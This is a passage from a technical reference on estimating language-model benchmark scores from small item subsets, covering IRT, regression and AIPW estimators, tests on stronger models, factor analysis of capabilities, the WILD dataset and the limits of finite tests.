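| Benchmark | Tasks run | Error, PTA-IRT | Error, best other IRT method | Error, random (calculated) |
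|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 30 of 300 | 4.5 points | 11.4 points | 6.9 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50 of 500 | 4.3 | 13.0 | 5.4 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 73 of 730 | 2.9 | 7.3 | 4.4 |
| SWE-bench Full | 229 of 2,294 | 4.8 | 7.3 | 2.5 |

PTA-IRT probably improves on random sampling for the smaller benchmarks, but on the largest one, random sampling should give about half the error of PTA-IRT. All the other IRT methods had higher errors than those calculated for random sampling. PTA-IRT ranked agents well, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.89, although Full and Pro had only 14 agents each.

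Its results also depend more on balancing difficulty than on trajectories. The average error rose from 4.1 to 5.4 points without trajectories in the selection step, and to 17.6 points without the difficulty groups.

Ayyad and colleagues' method can start with one earlier run of the same agent, though they recommend at least three. Duan and colleagues used 14 to 70 agents per benchmark and needed a complete log for each. An evaluator who has only past pass/fail results can still get much of the benefit by grouping tasks by past pass rate and sampling randomly from each group in proportion to its size.

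## Checking a chosen set on newer and stronger models

Methods that learn from source models are useful only if they work on models that didn't exist when the evaluator chose the items. The tests of mRMR showed that much stronger models can be a serious problem. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied this problem across 11 methods and 19 benchmarks in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*.

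### Similar targets and stronger targets

Seven of the benchmarks came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, six from HELM Lite and five from GLUE, an older collection of language tasks. The last was ImageNet, a set of 50,000 photographs to classify. Each benchmark had results for at least 84 models, according to the main text, though an appendix lists 83 for HELM Lite. Each target model was tested on only 50 items.

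In the first test, a random 75% of the models were source models and the rest were targets. In the second, the source models were the weakest half and the targets were the strongest 30%. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt repeated both tests 100 times. The table shows the average estimation error in points and the average change compared with the plain average of a random subset.

| Method | Error, similar targets | Change | Error, stronger targets | Change |
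|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset, plain average | 4.8 | | 4.6 | |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, regression | 2.7 | -42.1% | 12.8 | +185.5% |
| Random subset, regression | 2.9 | -37.2% | 13.6 | +203.3% |
| Items and weights optimized together | 3.0 | -36.1% | 8.2 | +86.0% |
| AIPW | 3.3 | -30.4% | 4.0 | -12.6% |
| gp-IRT | 3.3 | -29.9% | 4.7 | +5.1% |
| p-IRT | 3.5 | -25.0% | 5.1 | +16.1% |
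| Lasso (regression that keeps only 50 items) | 3.6 | -22.0% | 16.6 | +280.8% |
| PCA (fills in the response matrix) | 3.7 | -21.4% | 14.9 | +225.3% |
| Anchor Points, regression | 3.6 | -21.1% | 13.4 | +211.2% |
| Anchor Points, weighted average | 4.9 | +4.4% | 5.6 | +22.4% |

When the target models resembled the source models, most of the improvement came from the regression. Searching 10,000 subsets for a good one reduced the error only a little further. Bowyer and colleagues later gained more from choosing items, but they used larger subsets on most benchmarks.

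When the target models were stronger, AIPW was the only method that beat the plain average overall, and it did so on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. The search method, previously the best, did worse than the plain average on all 19.

The regression remained inaccurate on stronger target models even with more items. Its error was 13.6 points with 50 random items, 12.1 with 100 and 11.1 with 200, while the error of the plain average fell from 4.6 to 3.1 and then 2.0.

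### Why regression underestimates stronger models

Regression pulls its predictions toward the source models' average, which makes it accurate for similar models but causes it to underestimate stronger ones. Suppose the source models average 50% on the full benchmark, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each model's subset score differs from its full score by a random error with the same standard deviation. Half of the variance in subset scores is then random error. A source model that scores 10 points above average on the subset is typically only 5 points above average on the full benchmark, so the regression halves every difference from the average.

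For models similar to those it was fitted on, the regression reduces the typical error from 5 points to about 3.5. But a new model with a true score of 70% will score about 70% on the subset, and the regression will halve its 20-point lead over the earlier models' average and estimate 60%.

In this example, a larger subset would help because there would be less luck to correct for. In the real tests it helped very little, probably because the regression gives every item its own weight. With 200 weights to fit from only about 41 source models on HELM Lite, the ridge penalty pulls the estimates toward the source average.

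On ImageNet, when all the source models scored below 80%, regression still beat the plain average for targets that scored within the source models' range. Its estimates became much worse for targets above that range.

### Similarity between models

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt also measured how closely each target's passes and failures matched those of the source models. For each pair of models, they calculated

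similarity = (observed agreement - expected agreement) / (1 - expected agreement)

and then averaged over the source models. Agreement is the share of items that both models pass or both fail. Expected agreement is what two models with these scores would have if their results were unrelated.

For example, a target that scores 80% and a source model that scores 60% have an expected agreement of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%. If they agree on 72% of the items, their similarity is 0.16/0.44 = 0.36.

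Target models that were less similar to the source models tended to have larger errors under almost every method except the plain average, which doesn't use source models. This held after adjusting for the fact that very high and very low scores are easier to estimate. For random subsets with regression, the correlation between similarity and error was below -0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks.

However, a low similarity may mean that the target fails unusual items, or only that it is much stronger than the source model. If the target scores 95% and the source model 60%, they can agree on at most 65% of the items, even if the target passes everything that the source model passes. The agreement expected by chance is 59%, so their similarity cannot exceed 0.15.

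An evaluator can estimate similarity from the target's answers on a random subset and treat a low value as a warning.

### The AIPW estimator

Augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW) is a method that statisticians developed for missing data. It uses source models to predict the target's result on each item, then corrects those predictions with the real results.

The evaluator runs the target on n random items out of N and fits a regression that predicts its result on an item from the source models' results on that item. The regression can then give a prediction for every item in the benchmark. If a miss is the real result minus the prediction, then

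full score = average prediction over all items + average miss over all items

The evaluator already knows the first term and can estimate the second from the n sampled items:

estimate = average prediction over all items + (sample average - average prediction on the sample)

The average over all items combines the sampled items with the other N - n, so the same estimate can be written as

estimate = sample average + (N - n)/N × (average prediction on the rest - average prediction on the sample)

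Suppose a target runs 50 of 1,000 items and passes 60% of them. The average prediction is 0.55 on those 50 items and 0.62 on the other 950:

0.60 + 0.95 × (0.62 - 0.55) = 0.667

The predictions suggest that the sampled items were harder for this model than the rest, so AIPW raises the estimate from 60% to 66.7%.

This formula explains why AIPW stays more accurate on stronger models. If the regression underestimated the target by 10 points on every item, the two averages would be 0.45 and 0.52, and the estimate would still be 66.7%. If the predictions were useless, the difference between the two averages would be random and cancel out over many samples. *Calibeating Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes AIPW as "safe" because poor predictions make it less precise but do not bias it.

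That guarantee depends on drawing the items at random. Lin and colleagues' source correction uses the same formula, with the source average as the prediction, but they apply it to a chosen subset, so the guarantee does not cover their correction.

It also assumes that the evaluator did not fit the regression on the items used to correct it. An ordinary regression with a free intercept, fitted on the 50 sampled items, would have an average prediction of 0.60 on them rather than 0.55. The correction would then be zero, and the estimate would be the average prediction over the whole benchmark. Reusing the items in this way leaves a small bias, which shrinks faster than the sampling error as n grows. Cross-fitting, which *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) mentions as an option, largely avoids the problem. For example, the evaluator could fit the regression on 40 of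 the items, predict the other ten, and rotate until every item has a prediction.

### Why the gains are modest

AIPW's standard error depends on how much the prediction errors vary, while the plain average's depends on how much the results vary. If the correlation between predictions and results is r, AIPW's standard error is at best √(1 - r²) times the plain average's. The last column of the table shows how many random items the plain average would need to reach the same precision on a large benchmark.

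| Correlation r | Reduction in standard error | Random items equivalent to 50 with AIPW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 55 |
| 0.5 | 13% | 67 |
| 0.7 | 29% | 98 |
| 0.9 | 56% | 263 |

By this formula, the measured reductions of 30.4% for similar targets and 12.6% for stronger ones correspond to correlations of about 0.7 and 0.5. Predicting individual passes and failures is hard, especially with only 50 examples and a model unlike the source models.

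For stronger targets, AIPW with 50 items is about as accurate as 65 random items. It is a good choice for an evaluator who already has the source results, but collecting them only to save 15 items per model would rarely be worthwhile. With 200 items, the advantage on stronger targets fell to 2.3%. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt attribute the decline to the sample being a larger share of the benchmark, but by their formula the advantage would fall only from about 12% to 11% on a 1,000-item benchmark.

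They also conclude that the plain average beats every method if it gets twice as many items, even when the models are similar. Their averages don't fully support this, because with similar targets the plain average of 100 items had an error of 3.3 points, while regression on 50 random items had 2.9. The conclusion holds for stronger targets, where the plain average of 100 random items had an error of 3.1 points and AIPW with 50 had 4.0.

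### A checking procedure

Before relying on a chosen subset, an evaluator can test it on models that already have full results:

1. Choose the subset and fit the predictor using only models released before a cutoff date, then test both on later models. Repeat with several cutoffs.
2. Repeat the test with a whole model family held out, and again with the strongest models held out.
3. Draw at least 1,000 random subsets of the same size and calculate their errors on the same held-out models.
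4. Report the worst errors and their direction as well as the mean.
5. Check the strongest held-out models separately.

All of this reuses recorded answers, so it requires no new model runs.

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) has a useful design for the first step. It groups models into six-month periods, with eight models in each, then calibrates on one period and tests on the next. Each period includes weaker models as well as the best ones, so a method can't do well by always giving high estimates.

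A general rise in scores can also make a method look better than it is. Suppose the old models averaged 50% and three new ones score 68%, 70% and 72%. A method that predicts 70% for all three explains 99% of their variation around the old average but none of the variation among them. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026), which chooses whole benchmarks instead of items, found in one test on newer models that no method had any predictive value after it removed the shift in scores that the new models shared.

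Splitting models by date is usually a milder test than splitting them by strength, because many new models are no better than the old ones. In date-based tests by Ling and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues (who developed RepCore), the errors of tinyBenchmarks and random sampling differed by about a point or less. Training a predictor on the weakest half of models and testing it on the top 30% is harsher than most real situations, since a new model is usually only somewhat better than the best old one. An evaluator who expects a large jump in performance should still include this test.

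An evaluator who holds out a model family should also remove its fine-tuned versions and any models trained on its outputs. Bowyer and colleagues similarly avoided using runs of the same model at different temperatures as both source and target.

Comparing the chosen subset with the random subsets shows whether choosing the items helped. The evaluator should score the random subsets with the same predictor as the chosen subset, as well as with the plain average. Otherwise, an improvement that comes from regression may look like a benefit of item selection. A single random draw isn't enough because it may be unlucky, and Ling and colleagues used 10,000 draws.

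*BenchBrowser* (2026) uses random subsamples to estimate how well a subset of a given size could be expected to preserve a ranking, and treats that estimate as a ceiling. For a chosen subset, it is better used as a baseline, because good selection can preserve the ranking better than an average random draw.

The mean error can hide a serious failure. If a method is off by 1 point on 19 models and by 15 points on a twentieth, its mean error is only 1.7 points. The evaluator should plot signed errors against true scores, because a predictor that fails on strong models will usually underestimate all their scores.

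Finding no large errors on a few models is also weak evidence that the set will work on future ones. If none of 20 held-out models has an error above 5 points, up to 14% of similar future models could still have one, at 95% confidence. The share could be even higher if some of the 20 are related, because related models aren't independent tests.

### What a high rank correlation can hide

Suppose a subset ranks 20 models and reverses the order of the top five, but gets everything else right. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and the top five form 10 of them:

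tau = (180 - 10)/190 = 0.89

The subset ranks the fifth-best model first, despite a high tau of 0.89. The table compares this ranking with two others that get ten pairs wrong.

| Mistake in ranking 20 models | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho | True rank of the model placed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five reversed | 0.89 | 0.97 | 5th |
| Bottom five reversed | 0.89 | 0.97 | 1st |
| Every model swapped with a neighbor | 0.89 | 0.98 | 2nd |

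If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 - tau)/2, which is 5.3% for each of the three rankings. Tau does not show where in the ranking those pairs are.

Adding weak models inflates tau further. With 20 more models that are clearly worse than the first 20, reversing the top five would give a tau of 0.97. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) describes this effect in a comparison of how a language model and people ranked 75 search systems. Tau was 0.89 for all the systems and 0.84 without the 15 weakest.

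The evaluator should calculate tau for the top models alone, and also the gap in full-benchmark score between the best model and the one the subset ranks first. If the top five models score 82%, 81%, 79%, 78% and 76% on the full benchmark and the subset ranks the 76% model first, the gap is 6 points. A gap of half a point would hardly matter. Five models form only ten pairs, so results from several cutoff dates and a comparison with random subsets are especially important. If the full benchmark can't separate the top models, as happened with the top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified, no subset can establish their true order.

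### When to replace items

A subset that passes these tests will not stay reliable forever. The simplest safeguard is to run the full benchmark whenever a new model's estimated score is higher than the actual score of every source model. The new model then becomes a source model, so estimating the score of the next model of similar strength requires interpolation instead of extrapolation.

If a full run costs too much, the evaluator can audit the predictor on a random sample of items. Suppose the predictor estimates that a new model will score 70%, but the model passes 78% of 200 random items. The standard error of the audit score is about 2.9 points, so the 8-point gap is strong evidence that the prediction is too low. The evaluator should then use the audit score and refit the predictor.

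Refitting is enough if the benchmark still contains items that separate the new models. The evaluator needs new items when most of the compared models pass nearly every item, when the real work has changed, or when the items have leaked. Age alone can also matter. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 benchmarks with dated items. Recent evaluations predicted near-future performance better than older ones, which produced more large errors.

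Changing the items can raise or lower every model's score. To keep old and new results comparable, the evaluator should run several models of different strengths on both versions. Keeping some of the old items in the new set also helps, if they haven't leaked.

### Training on a small public set

Publishing a subset helps others reproduce a result, but it also gives developers a small set of items to tune their models to. If a model learns the answers to 20 items it would otherwise fail, its score rises by 0.2 percentage points on a benchmark of 10,000 items but by 20 points on a subset of 100.

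Developers can inflate a score without training on the items. If they test 20 equally good versions of a model on 100 public items, and any two versions disagree on 10% of those items, the best version will typically score about 4 points above the average. With 10,000 items, the difference would be about 0.4 points.

There appears to be no published measurement of how much developers have trained on a compressed subset, so the size of this problem is unknown. The closest evidence comes from comparisons between public and private items in ordinary benchmarks, and it is mixed:

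- *NitiBench+* (2026), a Thai legal benchmark, cites a study that privately rebuilt GSM8K and found some model families up to 13% weaker on the new version.
- *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a study of 20 models on a question-answering benchmark and a private twin of it. Some public scores were up to 16 points higher, although the two versions had passed four statistical tests of similarity.
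- On *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests the use of software tools, the gap between 500 public and 500 private tasks ranged from -0.8 to 9.6 points. The paper treats these gaps as a reason to investigate, since they do not prove that models had trained on the public tasks.
- *GIM* (2026) found no sign of inflated public scores among 47 model configurations.
- On *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of Australian clinical policy, 28 models scored an average of 3.8 points lower on the 30 public items than on the 112 private ones.

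The last result shows that a gap between public and private scores is weak evidence of a leak on its own, because one set may be harder than the other. Comparing a model's gap with the average gap of other models removes most of the effect of difficulty. But the check is imprecise when the public set is small. For a model that scores 70%, the gap between 100 public and 400 private items has a standard error of about 5 points, so even a sizable leak could go unnoticed.

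Evidence that repeated tuning can mislead developers also comes from outside language models. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) analyzes one competition entry that its developers tuned on 103 public images. Only the large improvements carried over to the private images.

*NitiBench+* divides its 1,670 items into a public set, a private test set and a reserve of 672 items that will replace the test set if it leaks. An evaluator using a compressed subset can similarly publish the selection method and some example items while keeping the scored items private.

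If the full benchmark is already public, hiding the choice of items only stops developers from targeting the subset. Even this may fail with a method such as mRMR, which tends to pick the same items each time, because a developer could run it on public source results and guess much of the subset. Drawing new random items for each round of testing avoids this problem, as long as all the models being compared run the same items.

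## What a small set shows about unseen tasks

The methods described so far estimate a model's score on the benchmark the items came from. Most people want to know how a model will do on other tasks, such as their own work. A subset can reproduce a benchmark's score almost perfectly and still predict performance on those tasks poorly.

If 100 MMLU items give every model's MMLU score to within a point, they can predict programming performance only about as well as the full MMLU score does. The accuracy of that prediction depends on how strongly MMLU and programming results correlate. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its collection. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. With a correlation of 0.73, a model's rank on one benchmark accounts for about half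 (0.73² = 53%) of the variation in ranks on another.

### How many abilities explain the scores

Factor analysis approximates all the scores as weighted sums of a few underlying quantities, called factors. If a few factors are enough for a close approximation, a small set of items can measure them and predict the remaining scores.

Several studies have found one dominant factor in models' benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that it explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with 77% of the possible scores missing. They hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the remaining scores for all the models. Predictions based on two factors had the lowest error,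 and their final method had a median error of 4.6 points. All 133 benchmarks count positively toward the main factor, which looks like general capability. The other factor separates coding and long-document benchmarks from those for competition mathematics and web search.

They also predicted the scores of 27 newly released models from the scores of earlier models and a few of each new model's own scores. The median error was 4.8 points when the method was given five of the new model's scores, and 2.6 when it was given ten. However, these medians count the given scores as predictions with zero error, so they understate the error on the scores the method had to predict. For a model with 30 published scores, ten of them given, the median over all 30 is about the 25th percentile of the errors on the other 20.

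Other analyses have found different numbers of factors. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found eight, including long-document comprehension and social judgment. The table adds two earlier studies that Zeng and Papailiopoulos summarize.

| Analysis | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac (2024) | 591 | 12 | 1 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 1 |
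| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | 2 |
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 | 3 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | 8 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding which factors to keep. Maimon and colleagues partly relied on a common rule that keeps any factor explaining more variation than one average task does. This rule is lenient, because random scores for 60 models on 44 unrelated tasks would produce about 18 such factors. Maimon and colleagues don't claim that eight is the only correct number of factors.

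The choice of models also has a large effect on how strongly benchmarks correlate. Suppose a model's score on each of ten benchmarks is the sum of its general ability and a skill specific to that benchmark, and that each specific skill has a standard deviation of 5 points. If the models range from tiny to frontier, general ability might have a standard deviation of 20 points. Any two benchmarks then have a correlation of 20²/(20² + 5²) = 0.94, and one factor explains 95% of the variation. Among frontier models alone, general ability might have a standard deviation of only 3 points. The correlation then falls to 3²/(3² + 5²) = 0.26, and the same factor explains 34% of the variation, even though the specific skills vary as much as before.

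In *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, Wang (2026) found this pattern on real leaderboards. The table shows the effective number of dimensions, which is 1 if a single factor explains everything and equals the number of benchmarks if they are all unrelated. In the invented example, this number would rise from 1.1 to 6.1.

| Leaderboard | Benchmarks or categories | All models | Stronger half |
|---|---|---|---|
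| Open LLM Leaderboard, version 2 | 6 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Versions 1 and 2 together | 12 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

Some of the increase is probably noise, because random errors on different benchmarks are unrelated and so look like specific skills. On a more varied collection of 31 benchmarks, the number was 7.1 for all 49 models and 5.7 for the stronger half.

Wang also split the 12 benchmarks in the second row randomly in half 500 times. In 92% of the splits, a different model ranked first on each half. An evaluator choosing between top models could therefore easily pick a different one with different benchmarks.

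Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the main factor's share fell from 92% for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% once reasoning models arrived. This is weak evidence because the later period had only four models, which can't differ along more than three dimensions.

The factors also depend on which benchmarks are in the data. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) found three factors, one for the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, one for the commonsense benchmarks HellaSwag and WinoGrande, and one for TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. The third factor might not have appeared without TruthfulQA in the data.

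### Whether the general factor extends to new tasks

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores rise together and produce a dominant general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a model with a high general factor should also do well on a task unlike any in the data. In a "contingent" world, developers improve many separate abilities at once because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent one, the general factor would not predict performance on a task that developers had not worked on.

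The second factor in Epoch AI's data is weak evidence for the contingent view. This factor separates Claude models from OpenAI's models, with the Claude models relatively good at agent tasks and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The data ended around GPT-5, but GPT-6 Astra's mixed results on Epoch's mathematics and software indexes fit the same pattern.

The general factor may also partly reflect model size. According to *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the factor in Ilić and Gignac's data correlated at about 0.6 with the number of parameters. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) built a statistical model in which model size influences capabilities but is separate from them. This model predicted scores on left-out benchmarks better than an earlier method that did not separate the two.

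### The WILD dataset

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (April 2026) provides the most direct test of prediction on unseen tasks. It introduced WILD, a matrix of 65 models' responses to the same 109,564 items. The items come from 27 datasets and are divided into 163 tasks, including mathematics, coding, finance, chemistry and reading comprehension.

The study repeatedly split the models at random into 55 source models and 10 target models. Each target answered a few items from some of the tasks, and the method predicted its scores on tasks it had not seen. (The study calls this extrapolation, a word that elsewhere in this reference means estimating models unlike the source models.)

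A factor analysis of WILD found one factor that explained almost 70% of the variation and two more that were larger than chance would produce. The study therefore used an IRT model with three abilities, including a general ability that affects every item.

### Why information becomes a matrix

In the multidimensional IRT that the WILD study builds on, each item has one discrimination, a, and a loading for each ability, which sets how much the item depends on it. With two abilities, the chance of passing is

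p = 1 / (1 + e^(-a(k₁θ₁ + k₂θ₂ - b)))

where k₁ and k₂ are the loadings. Suppose θ₁ is reasoning and θ₂ is legal knowledge. Model X has abilities of 2 and 0, and model Y has 0 and 2. An item about tax law depends equally on both, with loadings of 0.5 and 0.5, a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 1. Both models have a 50% chance of passing it. On a pure reasoning item with the same discrimination and difficulty, X has an 88% chance and Y has 12%.

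The tax item helps measure the sum of the two abilities but can't show which one a model has. A single number for information would hide this, so multidimensional IRT uses a matrix with a row and a column for each ability. Every cell below is multiplied by a²p(1 - p):

| | Reasoning | Law |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | k₁² | k₁k₂ |
| **Law** | k₁k₂ | k₂² |

The two diagonal cells measure information about each ability on its own, and the other two show how the item mixes them. For the tax item, all four cells equal 0.25. Adding more items with the same loadings never separates the two abilities, but adding one item that tests only reasoning begins to separate them.

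The evaluator adds the matrices of all the items run to the prior's matrix and inverts the sum. The result approximates the variance of each ability estimate and the covariance between them.

### V-optimal selection

When a benchmark measures several abilities, the evaluator has to decide which uncertainty matters most. V-optimal selection picks the item that most reduces total uncertainty in the predictions for the target tasks.

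In a simplified example, the two abilities each start with a variance of 1. Every available item measures only one ability and adds one unit of information about it, so an ability's variance after n items is 1/(1 + n). The target tasks contain nine items that depend on reasoning and one that depends on law, all with the same discrimination. The total to minimize is therefore nine times the reasoning variance plus the law variance.

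| Items run | Variance, reasoning | Variance, law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| One law | 1 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| One reasoning | 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 |
| One of each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Two reasoning | 0.33 | 1 | 4.0 |

A law item and a reasoning item carry the same amount of information, but the rule selects three reasoning items first. It selects a law item fourth because that lowers the total to 2.75, while another reasoning item would lower it only to 2.80. If the target tasks were mostly about law, the rule would do the reverse.

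The rule needs the loadings of the target items, which come from source models that have already run the target tasks. The evaluator therefore already has data on these tasks, and they are new only to the target model.

### How well 16 items predicted 112 tasks

Using items chosen one at a time from 16 tasks, the method predicted scores on 112 other tasks. Its average error was less than 7 points after 16 items and less than 6 points after 128. The table compares this with a separate test in which the items and the predicted score came from the same task. In that test, the "average" column mixes the target model's average on the items with the source models' average on the task.

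| Items run | Same task: average | Same task: regression | Same task: one-ability IRT | Same task: three-ability IRT | 112 unseen tasks: three-ability IRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.5 | 6.3 | 5.4 | 5.5 | under 7 |
| 128 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 | under 6 |

Sixteen items predict scores on unseen tasks almost as accurately as scores on the task they came from. Adding more items helps much less with unseen tasks than with the original task, because the extra items measure the shared abilities more precisely but don't show what is peculiar to each new task.

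The true scores are noisy too. Each comes from 128 items, so if a model passes 60% of the questions of some type, chance alone moves its measured score by about 3.5 points on average. IRT can remove part of this noise because it estimates which items are hard.

On unseen tasks, the simplest baseline predicts each task's average score among the source models, so running the target model on more items from other tasks doesn't improve the prediction. A separate regression for each target task was a stronger baseline. With a fixed set of items, it did better than three-ability IRT only at 1,024 items. One-ability IRT did about as well as three-ability IRT until 32 items, so extra abilities are of little use when there are too few answers to estimate them. With 128 adaptively chosen items, three abilities gave a lower error on every task in the task-by-task comparison. With 16 items, the hardest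 model to predict was Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics specialist, and using three abilities helped a lot for that model.

### Choosing cheap items

With GPT-4o, an average item about finding errors in tables costs 60 times as much as an MMLU question about world religions. The cost-aware rule therefore divides each item's V-optimal score by the average number of tokens that the source models used on it. For example, an item that reduces the total uncertainty by 4.5 and uses 6,000 tokens scores 0.00075. One that reduces it by 0.9 but uses 120 tokens scores 0.0075, so the rule picks it first.

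This reduced the tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000, about 84%. Random selection needed almost 400,000. Running the items that use the fewest tokens worked much worse. The rule that accounts for token use often chose MMLU's miscellaneous questions, which take about 120 tokens each. It rarely chose some other tasks that use few tokens, such as ARC, apparently because they were less informative.

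### Limits of the WILD results

The unseen tasks were often very similar to the seen ones. MMLU's 57 subjects count as 57 of the 163 tasks, so a model might answer questions about college biology and then get a predicted score for high school biology. Predicting scores on a task from a new area would probably be harder. WILD also consists mostly of short questions with clear answers, so the results don't show that 16 such items can predict scores on long agent tasks.

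The main analysis excludes reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering. They cost more to run, and their results depend on settings such as how long they may reason. In a small check with one reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, predictions of eight tasks from eight others were not significantly less accurate when the model reasoned. This is encouraging, but the models in the main analysis, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are far behind the current frontier. The random splits also made the target models similar to the source models, whereas in the previous section's tests, errors were largest for much stronger models.

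If nobody has run the new task, its items have no fitted loadings, so the evaluator has to predict results from their content. *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions* (2026) adds embeddings of the question text to a multidimensional IRT model, which predicted results better than alternatives without an IRT model. ADeLe's demand ratings, from the section on coverage, are another option. The ADeLe Team measured how often predictions based on the ratings gave an item the model passed a higher chance of success than an item it failed. For GPT-4o, the figure was 88% on new items from familiar tasks and 85% on items from unseen tasks, compared with 50% for guessing.

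### When one sample can serve many uses

WILD shows how well one method predicted performance on one collection of tasks. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) study what any finite test can guarantee.

They first consider an evaluator who wants a model's average performance on several known mixes of items. For example, one company's questions might be 80% mathematics and 20% law, and another's the reverse. The evaluator could draw a separate random sample for each company, or draw one sample that is half mathematics and half law and reweight the results. An item's weight is its subject's share of the company's questions divided by that subject's share of the sample. For the first company, that is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for mathematics and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for law.

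If the sample has 50 items of each kind and a model passes 75% of the mathematics and 50% of the law, the estimate for the first company is

(50 × 0.75 × 1.6 + 50 × 0.50 × 0.4) / 100 = 70%

The same answers give 55% for the second company.

Large weights make an estimate less precise, because a few answers then decide most of it. The chi-squared divergence measures this as the average of (weight - 1)² over the sample. Here it is 0.6² = 0.36 for both companies. The chi-squared radius, V, is the largest divergence among all the mixes when the evaluator uses the best possible shared sample. The number of items needed is at most proportional to

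(1 + V) × log(m/δ) / ε²

where m is the number of mixes, ε is the largest acceptable error, and δ is the acceptable chance that any of the estimates exceeds it. The table shows the first factor for several invented cases.

| Mixes to cover | 1 + V |
|---|---|
| One | 1 |
| Two, 80/20 and 20/80 | 1.36 |
| Two with nothing in common | 2 |
| Ten, each half shared core and half its own specialty | 4.3 |
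| Ten with nothing in common | 10 |

One sample serves many mixes well if the mixes overlap. Wu and colleagues prove that if the mixes have nothing in common, the required sample size grows in proportion to the number of mixes, whatever method is used. They also show that the dependence on V is unavoidable for many natural sampling methods, and that some dependence on log m remains even when V is small. An evaluator can handle an infinite family of mixes by covering it with a finite number of representative mixes and applying the same result to those.

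Unlike factor analysis and IRT, these guarantees require no assumptions about the model being tested. They do require the evaluator to know the mixes and draw the items at random, so they don't apply to a set chosen for high discrimination.

### Why tests cannot certify every case

A claim that a model is correct on every case is much harder to support. Suppose a model correctly adds any two whole numbers below 2²⁰ (about a million), except for one pair. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible pairs. A million different random tests have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of including that pair, so the model would almost certainly get the same perfect score as a flawless one.

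Wu and colleagues prove that this problem is general for black-box tests, where the evaluator sees only the model's answers. The argument goes as follows:

1. Imagine two models. One never fails, and the other fails on a block of 2M + 1 consecutive inputs at a random position.
2. If the evaluator makes T queries out of 2ⁿ possible inputs, the chance of hitting the block is at most T(2M + 1)/2ⁿ.
3. If this is no more than a quarter, then at least three quarters of the time the evaluator sees only correct answers from both models.
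4. The evaluator must then give the same estimate for both. Their true numbers of failures differ by 2M + 1, so the estimate is off by more than M for at least one of them.

In the addition example, M = 0 and n = 40, so even 2³⁸ queries, about 275 billion, would not reliably distinguish perfect addition from a single failure. Choosing the queries cleverly or adapting them to earlier answers doesn't help. Neither does limiting the model to a modest size, because a small circuit can check whether an input falls in the bad block.

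Tests can certify more if the evaluator knows something about how the model works. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether an odd number of certain bits are on. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If an evaluator knows that a model computes some parity function, a wrong one would therefore pass twenty random tests only about once in a million times. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for a language model, whose failures can be confined to a few unusual inputs.

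### Average performance and rare failures

A small set can give a useful estimate of average performance because rare failures hardly change the average. For the same reason, it provides little evidence about those failures. If a model passes all 100 random items, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence, which would mean 30,000 failures in a million uses. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 random items with no failures.

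Choosing the most informative items makes this problem worse because most selection methods leave out items that every source model passes. The IRT models in the WILD study drop such items during fitting and predict that any new model will pass them. That prediction is usually right, but it would miss a new model's failure on something all the earlier ones handled, such as a basic safety rule.

An evaluator who suspects where serious failures might occur can sample those cases more heavily. Suppose 1% of the questions users ask a medical assistant are about drug doses. A random sample of 300 questions would contain about three of them. Drawing 150 of the 300 from the dosing questions would provide much better evidence about that risk. If those 150 answers together count for 1% of the overall score, the estimate of average performance stays unbiased, though it is less precise than an estimate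 from 300 random questions. This works only for dangers the evaluator has thought of in advance.
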